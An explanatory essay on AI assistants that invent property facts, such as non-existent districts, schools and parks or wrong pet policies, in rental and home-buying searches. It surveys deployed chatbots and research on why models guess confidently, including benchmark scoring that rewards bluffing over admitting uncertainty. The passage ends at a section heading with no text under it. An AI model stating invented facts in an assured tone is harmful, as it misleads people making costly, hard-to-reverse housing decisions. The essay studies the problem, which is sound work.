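# Property facts invented by AI assistants: why they are a safety problem and how they are measured

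## What counts as an invented property fact, and where assistants state them

AI assistants are computer programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People looking for a home now ask them questions they used to ask an estate agent or letting office, such as which district suits a family, what a flat costs, whether the building takes dogs and where the nearest school is. The US Government Accountability Office noted in *AI Is Changing Home Buying and Renting* (2025) that property websites increasingly use chatbots to answer such questions. Some of the answers are false, including descriptions of parks, schools and districts that do not exist.

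People disagree about what kind of problem invented property facts are. Some regard the confident invention of a place as a safety failure in itself. Others treat it as a technical defect with known causes and remedies. Still others hold that property agents' professional duties and consumer law already cover false statements about property, however they were written. Evidence on how often assistants invent facts would help settle the argument, but the terms need defining first because two people counting "made-up facts" in the same answer can easily reach different totals.

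### From language model to assistant

A language model is a program that takes some text and calculates which words are likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Descriptions of suburban family houses tend to mention a primary school, and schools are often named after their suburb. A model that has learned these patterns can produce a plausible school name for a suburb that has no primary school, because prediction alone doesn't include checking whether the school exists.

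An assistant is a language model that its developer has trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The deployer, the firm that offers the assistant to customers, usually adds standing instructions (a name, a tone, subjects to avoid) and may connect it to other software, such as web search, a database of listings, a map or a calendar for booking viewings. The developer and deployer are often different companies, which matters when deciding who is responsible for a mistake.

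Researchers use the word hallucination for model output that is false or has no support in the source the model received. These are separate tests. An answer is factually accurate if it matches the world, and faithful if it matches the records the assistant had. If a landlord raised the rent yesterday and the listing still shows the old figure, an assistant that repeats the listing is faithful but wrong. An assistant could also ignore the listing and happen to guess the new rent, but nobody should rely on that answer, because it is unfaithful even though it is accurate.

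Grounding is the usual way of getting an assistant to answer from records. Software turns the customer's question into a search, fetches the matching listings or map entries, and adds them to the text the model reads before it writes a reply. The rental site Apartment List uses the term this way in *Stop Searching, Start Finding*, where it describes its ChatGPT app as grounded in the company's "real-time, verified inventory".

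Grounding does not settle what an assistant should do when the records lack the answer. While urging landlords to fill in every field, Stuart Richens, a vice president at the listing site Apartments.com, asked in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How ChatGPT helped persuade one couple to move to Ardmore from Mexico* (2026), "if you don't have it, how is the AI going to answer?" The assistant can abstain, which means saying that it does not know or cannot confirm something, or it can make a plausible guess.

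### Inventions, wrong details and false links

A false answer can invent an entity or misstate facts about real ones. An invented entity is a named building, district, amenity, road or similar thing that does not exist but that an assistant presents as real. An attribute error is a false detail about a real entity, such as a wrong price, size or pet policy. A relation error is a false link between real entities, such as a claim that a building is near a school that is actually on the opposite side of the city.

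For invented entities, it also matters whether the assistant accepts a fictional name from the customer's question or introduces an invented name that the customer had not mentioned.

A made-up case shows how these classes apply. Suppose a renter with a large dog asks a property website's assistant about Flat 9 at Alder Court, and adds that she has heard good things about the Millbrook Quarter, where she believes the building stands. The assistant replies:

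> Flat 9 is a two-bedroom flat of 78 square metres at $2,150 a month, and large dogs are welcome. Alder Court is in the heart of the Millbrook Quarter, five minutes' walk from Linden Primary School and right beside Harrow Gardens. The street is quiet at night.

Alder Court is real. The rest sorts as follows.

| Claim | The facts in the example | Class | Record that would check it |
|---|---|---|---|
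| Two bedrooms | Correct | No error | Listing or floor plan |
| 78 square metres | The listing and the floor plan both give 64 | Attribute error | Floor plan |
| $2,150 a month | The listing agrees, but the landlord now charges $2,300 | Attribute error, although faithful to the listing | The landlord's current prices |
| Large dogs are welcome | The building takes cats only | Attribute error | The landlord's pet policy or the lease |
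| In the Millbrook Quarter | The city has no such district | Invented entity: the assistant accepted the renter's name | Official place names, map data |
| Five minutes from Linden Primary School | The school is real and forty minutes away | Relation error | School directory, then a walking route on a map |
| Beside Harrow Gardens | No such park exists | Invented entity: the assistant introduced the name | The city's list of parks, map data |
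| Quiet at night | The listing contains nothing about noise | Unsupported claim, where abstention was the right answer | Perhaps a noise map, otherwise a visit |

The listing is the only record that a rental website's assistant is almost certain to have. In this case, checking against the listing settles the number of bedrooms and the floor area, gives the wrong result for the rent, and doesn't help with the district or the park. Names have to be checked against a reference register, which is a list of real entities, and registers have gaps. Residents use district names that no council has adopted, and developers coin new ones for their own projects. A name missing from the register may therefore be invented, but more checking is needed to establish that the place does not exist.

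Near misses are also hard to classify. If the school's full name were Linden Road Primary, most people would say the assistant had got a real school's name slightly wrong, but a program that requires an exact match would count the name as invented. Anyone who publishes a rate of invented names has to decide how to count such cases, and that decision can change the rate.

The two fictional places in the example also require different tests. A tester can put a made-up name like the Millbrook Quarter in a question and see whether the assistant treats it as real. Finding Harrow Gardens requires extracting every name from the answer and looking each one up. The classes are also not ordered by harm. The renter may never think about the non-existent park again, but the mistake about dogs could cost her a deposit.

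### Where the answers reach people

Angela Swartz, a Silicon Valley reporter, found that renters can increasingly search, ask questions and book tours "without talking to a person at all" (*How AI is changing the apartment search*, 2026). The programs they use instead get their facts from quite different sources.

General chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude have the widest range of sources and the least control over them. JoAnne Kim, one of the renters in The Philadelphia Inquirer, was living in Mexico when she described to ChatGPT what she and her husband wanted. It suggested Ardmore, Bryn Mawr and Chestnut Hill, in and around Philadelphia. After the couple chose Ardmore, she asked it for apartment communities there. No single firm supplies the data for these answers. The model draws on the text it learned from and on whatever web pages it finds. Charlie Marshall, who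 leases apartments for the company that manages the Kims' new building, found that a former resident's praise on the forum Reddit "was apparently gold for ChatGPT". His company has since reorganized its website to make its details easier for chatbots to extract. An answer may therefore rest on a stranger's recollection or a landlord's marketing, and no one reads it before the renter does. Kim then read reviews and talked to property managers. Jack Olmanson, who used Claude for a similar move, advises renters to verify everything a chatbot tells them.

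Portals, the websites that collect listings from many landlords and agents, have also built assistants. Zumper says its assistant, Zoe, can answer "virtually any renter question about a property or its neighborhood" (HousingWire, *Rental portal Zumper launches ’Zoe’ AI assistant*). But *Rental Chatbots Get It Wrong* (SmarterArticles, 2026) summarizes Swartz's reporting that Zoe works from the property's Zumper listing, even for questions about the surrounding area.

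RentCafe's assistant Ren shows the same gap between a building and its neighbourhood. Ren became available across the United States on 20 August 2026 (RentCafe, 2026). It takes its information "from what property managers provide", and RentCafe promises that it will not make up "a property, a price or an amenity". The promise does not mention districts, and in the company's sample conversation Ren recommends five real districts of Minneapolis, including Dinkytown and Whittier, as convenient for public transport. A landlord's entry for one building is an odd source for a judgement about a whole district, and RentCafe does not explain where else the judgement might come from.

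Apartments.com Ai, which CoStar Group (2026) launched in June, has more data to draw on. CoStar owns Apartments.com and collects property data on a large scale. It lists "neighborhood intelligence" among the assistant's sources, along with prices, photographs and 3D tours. Its chief executive calls the product a "trusted rental advisor". Neither CoStar's announcement nor RentCafe's description of Ren mentions anyone checking answers before renters see them.

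Several portals also offer their listings inside general chatbots. With the app described in RentCafe's *Your happy place is just a conversation away*, the portal supplies listings, prices and availability, while the conversation takes place in ChatGPT. In Europe, Palmquist (2026), in *Europe just connected listings directly to ChatGPT, Claude*, reported that a large property network had opened its entire catalogue to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI Overview. Apartment List invites renters to ask its ChatGPT app about natural light or the bicycle ride to work. Verified listings can establish that a flat exists and is to let, but they include details about its natural light only if somebody entered them.

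When a renter contacts a building, the reply may come from a leasing agent, a term that now often means software the landlord has deployed. EliseAI, a New York company, is a large supplier. Its technology runs AI Assist, which answers renters on participating Zillow rental listings using "the property details provided". Zillow tells renters when they are talking to AI Assist and lets a property manager join the conversation. But the assistant replies instantly, so the manager can correct an answer only after the renter has received it. EliseAI's *Renters Who Use AI Assist Are 43% More Likely to Apply* (2026) reports that over half of enquiries arrive outside business hours, so a correction may not come until morning.

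Disclosure is vaguer elsewhere. The newsletter Forney's Findings reproduced a notice in which Bozzuto Management, a landlord's agent that uses EliseAI, warned that replies "may be human and/or AI generated". According to EliseAI's website, as quoted in the newsletter, 86.7% of conversations need no human. The firm has reason to raise that share, because its chief executive told OpenAI in an interview that the percentage of a workflow the software can automate is a key measure of success. The chief executive added that the renter's experience also matters a lot.

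Landlords of very different sizes use such agents. SmarterArticles, again drawing on Swartz, describes Eva, which greets prospective tenants on the websites of Essex Property Trust's buildings in Menlo Park and Redwood City. It also describes a Palo Alto property manager who set up his own database for an AI tool to answer from. These agents normally get their facts from the landlord or manager, so they can't properly answer questions about anything missing from the landlord's records.

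Finally, brokers and estate agents use general chatbots to draft the descriptions in their advertisements. The broker supplies the facts, sometimes in a few hasty notes, and can read the draft before it is published. That safeguard depends on the broker knowing the area and reading the draft. It failed when an advertisement for a house in Farley, Australia, named schools that do not exist. Portals' assistants answer from listings, so they can repeat such errors in later answers.

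### How many people use them

Estimates of use vary widely, and most come from vendors, meaning firms that sell assistants or run the sites that carry them. Zumper found that the share of renters using AI tools in their search rose from 4.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025, when it reached 15% in large coastal cities. The 2025 figures come from 6,019 adults whom Zumper surveyed between July and September through its own site and PadMapper, another rental site. In Canada, the listing site Rentals.ca, also a vendor, put the figure at 28.5% of 1,194 respondents in May and June 2026, according to REMI Network's *AI adoption surges among Canadian renters* (2026). The highest of these estimates comes from a Realtor.com survey reported in National Mortgage Professional's *AI Searches Grow In Popularity Among Home Shoppers* (2025), in which 82% of respondents said they used AI for "real estate insight",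 which could include asking about mortgage rates. The surveys can't be combined to show a trend because they cover different countries and dates and ask different questions.

The best recent figure for buyers comes from Bank of America's *More Americans Favor Buying Over Renting for the First Time Since 2023* (2026), an online survey of 2,000 adults in April and May. The bank is a mortgage lender with an interest in home sales, but it was not promoting a property chatbot. The survey found that 20% of prospective buyers and current homeowners had used AI for home-buying research in the past year, rising to 32% among Gen Z, the youngest adults. Of the prospective buyers who had used AI, 57% had used it to estimate costs such as mortgage payments, and 52% to research neighbourhoods, market trends or property values. Invented districts and schools would mostly appear in answers to the second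 kind of question.

User satisfaction is a poor guide to how often assistants state invented property facts, because a renter who never looks for Harrow Gardens has no reason to complain about it. In the Canadian survey, 72.6% of those who had used AI tools called the experience helpful, although Now Toronto reported that some users complained of outdated information and a weak grasp of the local market.

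EliseAI, which sells software to landlords, claims to power one in six apartments in the United States. The software handles maintenance requests and lease renewals as well as questions from prospective tenants, so the figure counts homes on the system, and the number of renters who have asked it about a home is unknown. EliseAI also reports that people who engaged with AI Assist on Zillow were 43% more likely to apply for a flat. The comparison is between renters who chose to chat and people who enquired at buildings without the assistant, and keener renters may be more willing to chat. Even if so, the people receiving these answers are unusually close to signing a lease.

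## The view that inventing a place is a safety failure in itself

Zhu and Han (2025), two researchers at the Chinese property brokerage Beike, put this view most clearly in *REAL*, which tested how well language models could stand in for estate agents in Beijing. They justified their test for invented entities on the grounds that a human agent "usually doesn't make up non-existent entities", and a model acting as an agent should not either. By this standard, an agent who names a school that does not exist has failed at the job, even if the customer never acts on the information.

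Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) base their argument in *HabitatAgent* on the consequences of wrong answers. They describe a housing adviser in which several AI programs divide up the work, including checking answers. They call choosing a home "consequential and largely irreversible" and warn that misstated numbers, mixed-up buildings and hallucinated amenities "can directly mislead irreversible decisions". The lead author is chief technology officer of Fangdongdong, the company that offers the product, and so has a commercial reason to stress the danger of unchecked answers.

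Neither paper calls an invented place a safety failure, and Yang and colleagues use the word "safety" only for a separate compliance filter. But the papers' claims include most of the premises of a safety argument. The person asking knows little about the area, and the assistant seems well informed. The decision is expensive to reverse, and the assistant's inventions sound just like its true statements. The same model advises many people, and some of what it writes is published, where later assistants may read it. If all this is true, invented places expose people to harm that they can't easily guard against.

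### The premises

The easiest premise to accept is that the customer doesn't know the area. Yang and colleagues describe "pervasive information asymmetry" in housing, and a person moving from another country, as JoAnne Kim did from Mexico, may not know a single street. "Asymmetry" is slightly misleading here because it suggests that the adviser knows more, and an assistant describing a fictional district has no more information about it than the customer has. The customer is still at a disadvantage because nothing in the answer reveals this.

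The premise that the decision is hard to undo holds for a purchase and, to a lesser degree, for a lease. Yang and colleagues cite transaction costs, the difficulty of selling quickly and the way early choices narrow later ones. None of this applies to the conversation itself, and viewings and paperwork normally come between an assistant's answer and a signature. Each is a chance to notice the error, so the premise is strongest for errors that go unnoticed through those steps. It also has some force when a buyer rules out homes early. If an invented school draws her to one suburb, she may never find out what homes she missed in another.

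The claim that inventions sound like facts has broad support. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of research, ranks factual hallucination among the least noticeable errors because models often state fiction in a confident tone. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), which offers cautions for individual chatbot users, warns that such answers can lead to wrong financial decisions. Both discuss chatbots in general, and neither measured what property customers believe. Invented place names seem especially hard to spot because, unlike rents, names have no normal range against which a wrong one might look odd. One of Zhu and Han's fictional estates, Poly Yujing Residence, carries a real developer's name, and the models they tested tended to introduce such places to the customer instead of questioning them.

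Scale is the premise that most clearly separates software from a careless agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence on AI risks, accepts that human professionals also make mistakes, but it gives other reasons to worry about AI failures, including their potential scale, the difficulty of predicting them and people's tendency to trust confident answers uncritically. A leasing agent who misdescribes a street misleads the people she meets, while software like EliseAI's answers renters in many buildings at once. AI agents that share an underlying model may also fail together, although evidence of this from systems in use is limited.

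Still, a model that invents places may not invent the same one for everyone. Answers vary from one run to the next, which is why IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, recommends repeating tests. Some invented names recur often enough for outsiders to claim them, but in other cases thousands of customers are exposed to the model's tendency to invent places rather than to one particular falsehood. Scale also helps with repairs, because a deployer that fixes the fault fixes it for every later conversation, which no brokerage can do with its staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that hallucinations had generally become less likely since January 2025 while commercial use had grown greatly, so the number of people misled could have risen or fallen.

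The last premise, that a published invention can become a source, has the weakest evidence. An invention was published in Farley, where the agency LJ Hooker used ChatGPT's description of a rental home, including its non-existent schools. The nearest case to an invention becoming a source comes from hotels. CREX, a start-up, turns hotels' invoices and electricity bills into carbon reports for AI search and booking systems to read and rank, and IMDA lists fabricated emission figures among CREX's potential safety risks. An error could spread through these reports, but the case doesn't show that one has. Yang and colleagues guard against a smaller version of the problem by letting HabitatAgent update its long-term memory of a customer only from answers that have passed its checks.

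If an invented school got from a published listing into the records used by a portal's assistant, it would be hard to catch. The assistant would be repeating what the records say, so its answer would pass a test of faithfulness to them.

### Safety, reliability or quality

Whether invented property facts are a safety problem depends partly on what "safety" means. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines two common uses of the term "AI safety". It defends the broad use, which refers to research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. The narrow use concerns catastrophic risks from future systems. A tenant who signs the wrong lease because an AI assistant invented a school has been harmed by an AI system, so her case falls under only the broad use.

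One objection to using "safety" this broadly is that a word covering both an invented park and human extinction doesn't help people decide what to work on first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would have people judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, not by whether it is labeled safety. That seems right, but it means that calling invented places a safety problem doesn't show that they are an important one.

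The safety argument about property is unrelated to loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A landlord whose assistant invents a park can still switch the assistant off. The report treats hallucination and loss of control separately, and its examples of hallucination include a customer-service case involving a non-existent reduced fare for bereaved passengers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also separates building reliable systems from assessing loss-of-control risk, but includes both in its safety agenda. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists loss of control among catastrophic risks, but its definition of an AI incident also covers property loss, which could include a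 forfeited deposit.

In official guidance on everyday assistants, whether a false answer counts as a safety failure tends to depend on the stakes. IMDA calls plausible falsehoods "a safety risk when the correctness of the app output has real-world implications", and gives medicine and law as examples. It also expects a different level of accuracy from a medical diagnosis app than from a general customer enquiry app. China's national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), puts accuracy under "model output safety". It lists grossly inaccurate content as a safety risk for services with higher requirements, such as medical and financial information services.

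Property is missing from the Chinese list, although Beike Zhaofang, a Beike company, was among the standard's drafters. The wording would fit invented places badly anyway, because it concerns content at odds with "common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception", and there is no mainstream perception of a housing estate that most people have never heard of. The choice between "safety" and "security" in English is also partly the translator's, because the Chinese term covers both. So neither document settles whether advice about a home is more like a diagnosis or a question about a refund.

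The OECD's monitor of AI incidents includes an entry titled *LJ Hooker Apologizes for AI-Generated Real Estate Listing Error*. It classes the Farley advertisement as an AI incident, with "Safety" among the principles at stake and economic or property harm among the harms. These labels are not official backing for treating the error as a safety failure, because an AI system generated them and the OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

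AI developers disagree with one another too. OpenAI publishes hallucination rates beside results on harmful content on a "safety evaluations hub", according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. When it released its GPT-4o model, OpenAI cited fewer factual errors as one reason its models had become safer. Microsoft (2025) instead listed groundedness (how far an answer rests on its sources) with fluency and relevance under "Performance and Quality Metrics" in its testing tools, and kept "Risk and Safety Metrics" for harmful content and attacks. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of threats to AI models that handle images as well as text, calls hallucination "mainly a reliability issue rather than a security issue involving active attackers". This is a weaker disagreement than it may appear,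 because distinguishing hallucination from deliberate attacks does little to show whether hallucination hurts anyone.

Whether a deployer treats an invented place as a safety failure or a quality problem can change what it does about it. IMDA recommends "hard-gates" for severe or irreversible harm, where even rare failures are unacceptable, and looser comparisons with human staff or competing products in other cases. Its example is Litmus, a service that tests Singapore government chatbots. The default pass mark is 95% safe responses, but a single output that could mislead citizens calls for investigation, whatever the overall score. A property website that followed the same rule would investigate every invented school, while one that treated inventions as a quality problem could average them with fluency and release the assistant.

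However, a strict rule needs to be balanced, because an assistant that doubted every name would never accept a fictional one but would also tell customers that genuine estates do not exist. Zhu and Han also count such denials as hallucination.

### Is an invented place worse than a wrong detail?

The argument so far also applies to other invented property facts. A wrong pet policy also sounds like a fact, reaches many people and can lead to an expensive mistake. It is arguably the more dangerous error because it is harder to check. A renter can look for Harrow Gardens on a map and find that it isn't there. To learn that Alder Court takes only cats, she has to ask the landlord or read the lease, and she may not think to do so after the assistant has told her that large dogs are welcome.

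Fraud aside, an invented home is in a sense safer than invented surroundings. Nobody can view the home or move into it, so the customer loses some time and then discovers the error. Invented surroundings can do more damage because the home itself is real. If an assistant invents a school beside a real flat, the customer can rent or buy the flat believing the school exists.

Medical researchers have also found problems with simply counting errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that two hallucinations can be equally false while one carries far more risk, for example because it tells a patient to take a treatment. Its proposed test therefore looks for language that could plausibly lead to harm if someone acted on it. A property version would probably rate "large dogs are welcome" as riskier than "beside Harrow Gardens". By contrast, HabitatAgent's checks are stricter about names, requiring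 a score of 0.90 for their correctness and 0.85 for facts such as price and size. Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The reply is that people may not check a fact even when it is easy to check. Renters look up a park when they have some reason to doubt it, and a confident answer removes that reason. Marketing an assistant as a trusted adviser, as CoStar does, also gives them little encouragement to check. This reply is plausible, but it applies equally to pet policies, so it shows that invented places can do harm but not that they are worse than other errors.

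The comparison with human agents also raises problems for this view. Zhu and Han give no figures for their claim about what agents usually do. Agents have long described small flats as cosy and distant stations as close, and an agent who calls a real school "nearby" when it is forty minutes away has made a relation error. Most customers expect some exaggeration from a person who wants the sale and allow for it, but they may not do the same for software, even when a landlord has deployed it. IMDA suggests human performance as a possible pass mark when software takes over a person's work, but someone would first have to count how often human agents invent places. If they almost never do, as Zhu and Han assume, an assistant that occasionally does falls below that standard.

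Their principle is about making entities up, but their test also measures something slightly different. It puts a fictional name in the customer's question and checks whether the model accepts it. A human agent new to the area might accept the name for a while too, reasonably assuming that the customer had seen the place. That assumption wouldn't excuse the agent for describing the estate's gardens, and it doesn't apply to an assistant that introduces an invented name unprompted.

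The best reason to treat invention as a failure in itself is that it shows the assistant can make a specific claim without a source, in the same tone as the claims it took from the listing. A wrong pet policy may come from an old record, which can be updated, but a park that appears in no record usually has no such explanation. An invented park therefore gives the customer reason to doubt the rest of the answer, including the parts that are true.

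That doubt may not extend to everything the assistant says about a property. An assistant might copy rents and floor areas reliably from a listing and guess only about the neighbourhood, in which case an invented park would be poor evidence that the rent is wrong. It would help to know whether assistants that invent more places also get more prices, sizes and pet policies wrong. If they do, invented places should be taken seriously because anyone with a map can spot them, and they are a sign of possible errors that a map would not show.

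## The view that invention is a technical defect with known remedies

Model developers and property portals tend to treat an invented park as an engineering fault. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinations "need not be mysterious" and traces them to how developers train and test models. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. Portals make the simpler claim that an assistant answering from real listings does not need to invent anything. If the developers and portals are right, invented places are a temporary problem, and customers mainly need to know which firms have applied the fix.

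### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with agreed answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose one of them asks for the primary school nearest a certain building, and the model has a possible answer with a 20% chance of being right. Guessing scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Even with a 1% chance of being right, guessing would have the higher average score, and it can never score lower than "I don't know" because a wrong answer also gets zero.

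Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination. They compare models to students who bluff in exams, except that students later learn outside school that bluffing can hurt them, while developers keep judging models by exam-like benchmarks.

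Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The preprint's list of examples gives 2, which is a slip.) The guess about the school now scores, on average:

> (0.2 × 1) − (0.8 × 3) = −2.2

Abstaining still scores zero, so it is now the better choice. A model that is exactly 75% sure breaks even, and a surer one should answer. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction rises to 9 points and the same guess scores −7.

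The 75% rule can reverse a ranking. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia, assuming that the models had seen the answers in training. They separately asked about things that do not exist, such as a fictional brand of printer, and counted how often each model described them as real. The table applies the rule to the results for five of the models.

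| Model | Right (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) | Points per 100 questions under the 75% rule | Fictional things accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.6 | 4.1 | 43.3 | −77 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.8 | 20.0 | 40.2 | −81 | 40.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.6 | 56.8 | 11.6 | −3 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.1 | 52.0 | 17.9 | −24 | 24.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 17.7 | 63.6 | 18.7 | −38 | 39.8 |

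GPT-4o wins easily under ordinary scoring but drops to fourth under the 75% rule, where all five models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Applying the rule here is a little unfair because nobody had told the models about a penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated in the question so that a model can adjust. The models also date from 2024, so the table illustrates the arithmetic but provides little evidence about current products.

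Still, the two Llama 70B models are the same size, and the later one, 3.3, got more questions right but also accepted many more fictional things as real. This is what one would expect if a developer had been chasing accuracy scores, but it isn't proof, because Meta may have changed other things between the two versions.

### Names that training text barely mentions

Because guessing does harm mainly when a model doesn't know the answer, Kalai and colleagues also explain why there are so many answers models don't know. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They expect that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training, when it has only learned to predict text.

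The reasoning goes back to a method of Alan Turing's for estimating what a sample has missed. Someone who walks around a city and meets most of its street names only once has probably missed a lot of streets. In the same way, a large share of facts seen once suggests that many others never appeared at all. The full result is:

> error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and is usually small after the first stage. Each birthday has 364 possible wrong dates, so the second term subtracts only about half a percentage point. The third term approaches zero as N grows.

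Kalai and colleagues don't discuss place names, but their argument applies to them fairly well. A famous park appears in thousands of documents, while a playground in a new suburb may appear in a single planning notice. The fit is imperfect because place names have patterns. A school often takes its suburb's name, so a guess will sometimes be right, and wrong guesses will be more believable than a random date. The theorem also concerns questions that have a true answer, whereas no amount of training text contains a true description of a district that does not exist.

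The result is a minimum for models after the first stage, and Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that anyone could build a program that never hallucinates by joining a database of questions and answers to a calculator and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. A portal's old search form was close to such a program. It could only return what was in the database, so it couldn't invent a park. Portals added conversation so that renters could ask for things the form couldn't handle, and a model may have to guess when answering those questions.

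Rarity does not fully explain invention either. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions about scientists and found that they made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. In one setting of a Claude model, the error rate fell from 34.19% to 17.40%, so the models were not simply picking famous names. The paper attributes the errors to learned links between a person and an institution, award or field, which can override the condition that decides the question. A property assistant might similarly link a district so strongly with young families that it recommends the district for its schools to someone who asked for nightlife.

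*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves "confabulation" for cases where a model gets a fact wrong however the question is worded, and uses "semantic illusion" for cases where the same model can answer correctly if the question is worded differently. An invented park is most likely a confabulation. A relation error about a well-known school could be a semantic illusion, in which case more training text would not necessarily fix it, because the model already has the fact and fails to use it.

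### When an unfamiliar name passes as familiar

A model that reliably detected unfamiliar names could decline to describe them. Researchers have found signals inside models that perform part of this task. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a set of computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is on by default and leads the model to reply that it has too little information. When a question mentions the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known answer" signal suppresses this default and the model answers. When a question mentions the unknown name Michael Batkin, the default stays on and the model declines. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" signal for Batkin, the model replied that he plays chess.

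The same thing can happen without anyone interfering. Anthropic found that the signal can misfire when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The signal then suppresses the default reply, and the model produces a plausible answer.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar signals in Google's small Gemma 2 models, and theirs worked for cities as well as for players, films and songs. Strengthening the signal for unknown names made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every question. Strengthening the signal for known names reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about a non-existent player. In one of their examples, "San Francisco" set off the known signal, while "Anthon", a small town in Iowa, set off the unknown one. The signals track what the model has learned, so a real place can register as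 unknown.

That distinction matters a great deal for neighbourhoods. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) gave four small Polish models the names of famous, obscure and invented cities, athletes, writers and musicians, with 42 names in each group. The models' internal activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but it separated famous names from real but obscure ones just as well. An assistant that abstained whenever a name looked unfamiliar would probably decline to answer questions about real villages too.

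The Polish models hardly ever abstained anyway. Brzezinka counted two refusals and one hedged reply in 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of whom were invented. Recognising a name also didn't guarantee correct answers about the person. Under the strictest grading, the largest model was consistently right about only 19 of the 42 famous athletes.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for how a model can contain a warning signal and still answer. They examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Just before each reply, they compared the model's strongest leaning towards an answer with its strongest leaning towards abstention. The parts of the model that favour answering tended to act early, while those that favour abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. On average,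 the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range of 11% to 41%. Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

These are small models, and the largest commercial ones may behave differently. But *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna still claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14–20% of made-up personal names. The rate could be higher or lower for estates and districts. Their names often contain familiar parts, such as the real developer's name in the fictional Poly Yujing Residence, and it seems plausible that this makes false recognition more likely.

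### Going along with the question

A renter who asks what the schools are like in the Millbrook Quarter assumes the district exists. Most text that follows such a question makes the same assumption, so a model trained to continue text is likely to make it too. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* describes how an error can then snowball, as the model elaborates on a flawed premise to stay consistent with what came before. If the district doesn't exist, the model can go on to invent a description, a high street and a bus route for it.

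Benchmark scoring probably contributes too. If nearly every question has an answer, a model gains no points by doubting one. Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations in which even leading models did not reliably abstain from answering questions with false premises, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably fixed the problem.

Making a model generally more cautious doesn't necessarily help. Claude 3 Haiku abstained on 63.6% of the questions it should have been able to answer, more than any other model in the table, but it still accepted almost 40% of the fictional things. Llama 3.1 405B abstained nearly as often and accepted 6.9%. Declining a hard question and noticing that its subject does not exist seem to be partly separate skills.

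### The developers' remedy: abstention

The developers' first proposal is to change the tests to penalise wrong answers, which would make abstention worthwhile. OpenAI argues that adding a few new tests would not be enough, because "models will keep learning to guess" while the main scoreboards reward lucky guesses. Many organisations would have to rescore benchmarks that they already use to advertise their models, and no single developer can make that happen.

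A developer can change its own training without waiting for anyone else. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), models trained by trial and error earned a reward for "I don't know" as well as for correct answers. Moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This training needs questions whose answers a program can check, such as the mathematics problems in the experiments. For local place names, somebody would have to compile an answer key from a reference register.

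A deployer that can't retrain a model can instead put the payoff rule in its instructions, an approach studied in *I-CALM* (2026). The difficulty is getting the model to act on the number in those instructions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt to train models on stated thresholds failed to produce different behaviour at different thresholds. The paper proposes a training method intended to let the model adjust its decisions to whatever threshold the instructions contain.

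Confidence thresholds that deployers could set themselves would suit property well. A landlord might require 95% confidence for a statement about dogs, where a mistake can cost a tenant her deposit, and accept less for a remark about cafés. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harms, but consider this impractical for general benchmarks because harms differ between uses. A portal's operator knows what its assistant is for, so it is better placed to choose a threshold.

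The scoring rule treats each question as having one answer, but in a typical reply an assistant describing a flat may make six claims at once. If each claim has a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all six are right only 53% of the time. To apply the rule to such a reply, the assistant would have to judge each claim separately and drop the doubtful ones.

### The portals' remedy: grounding

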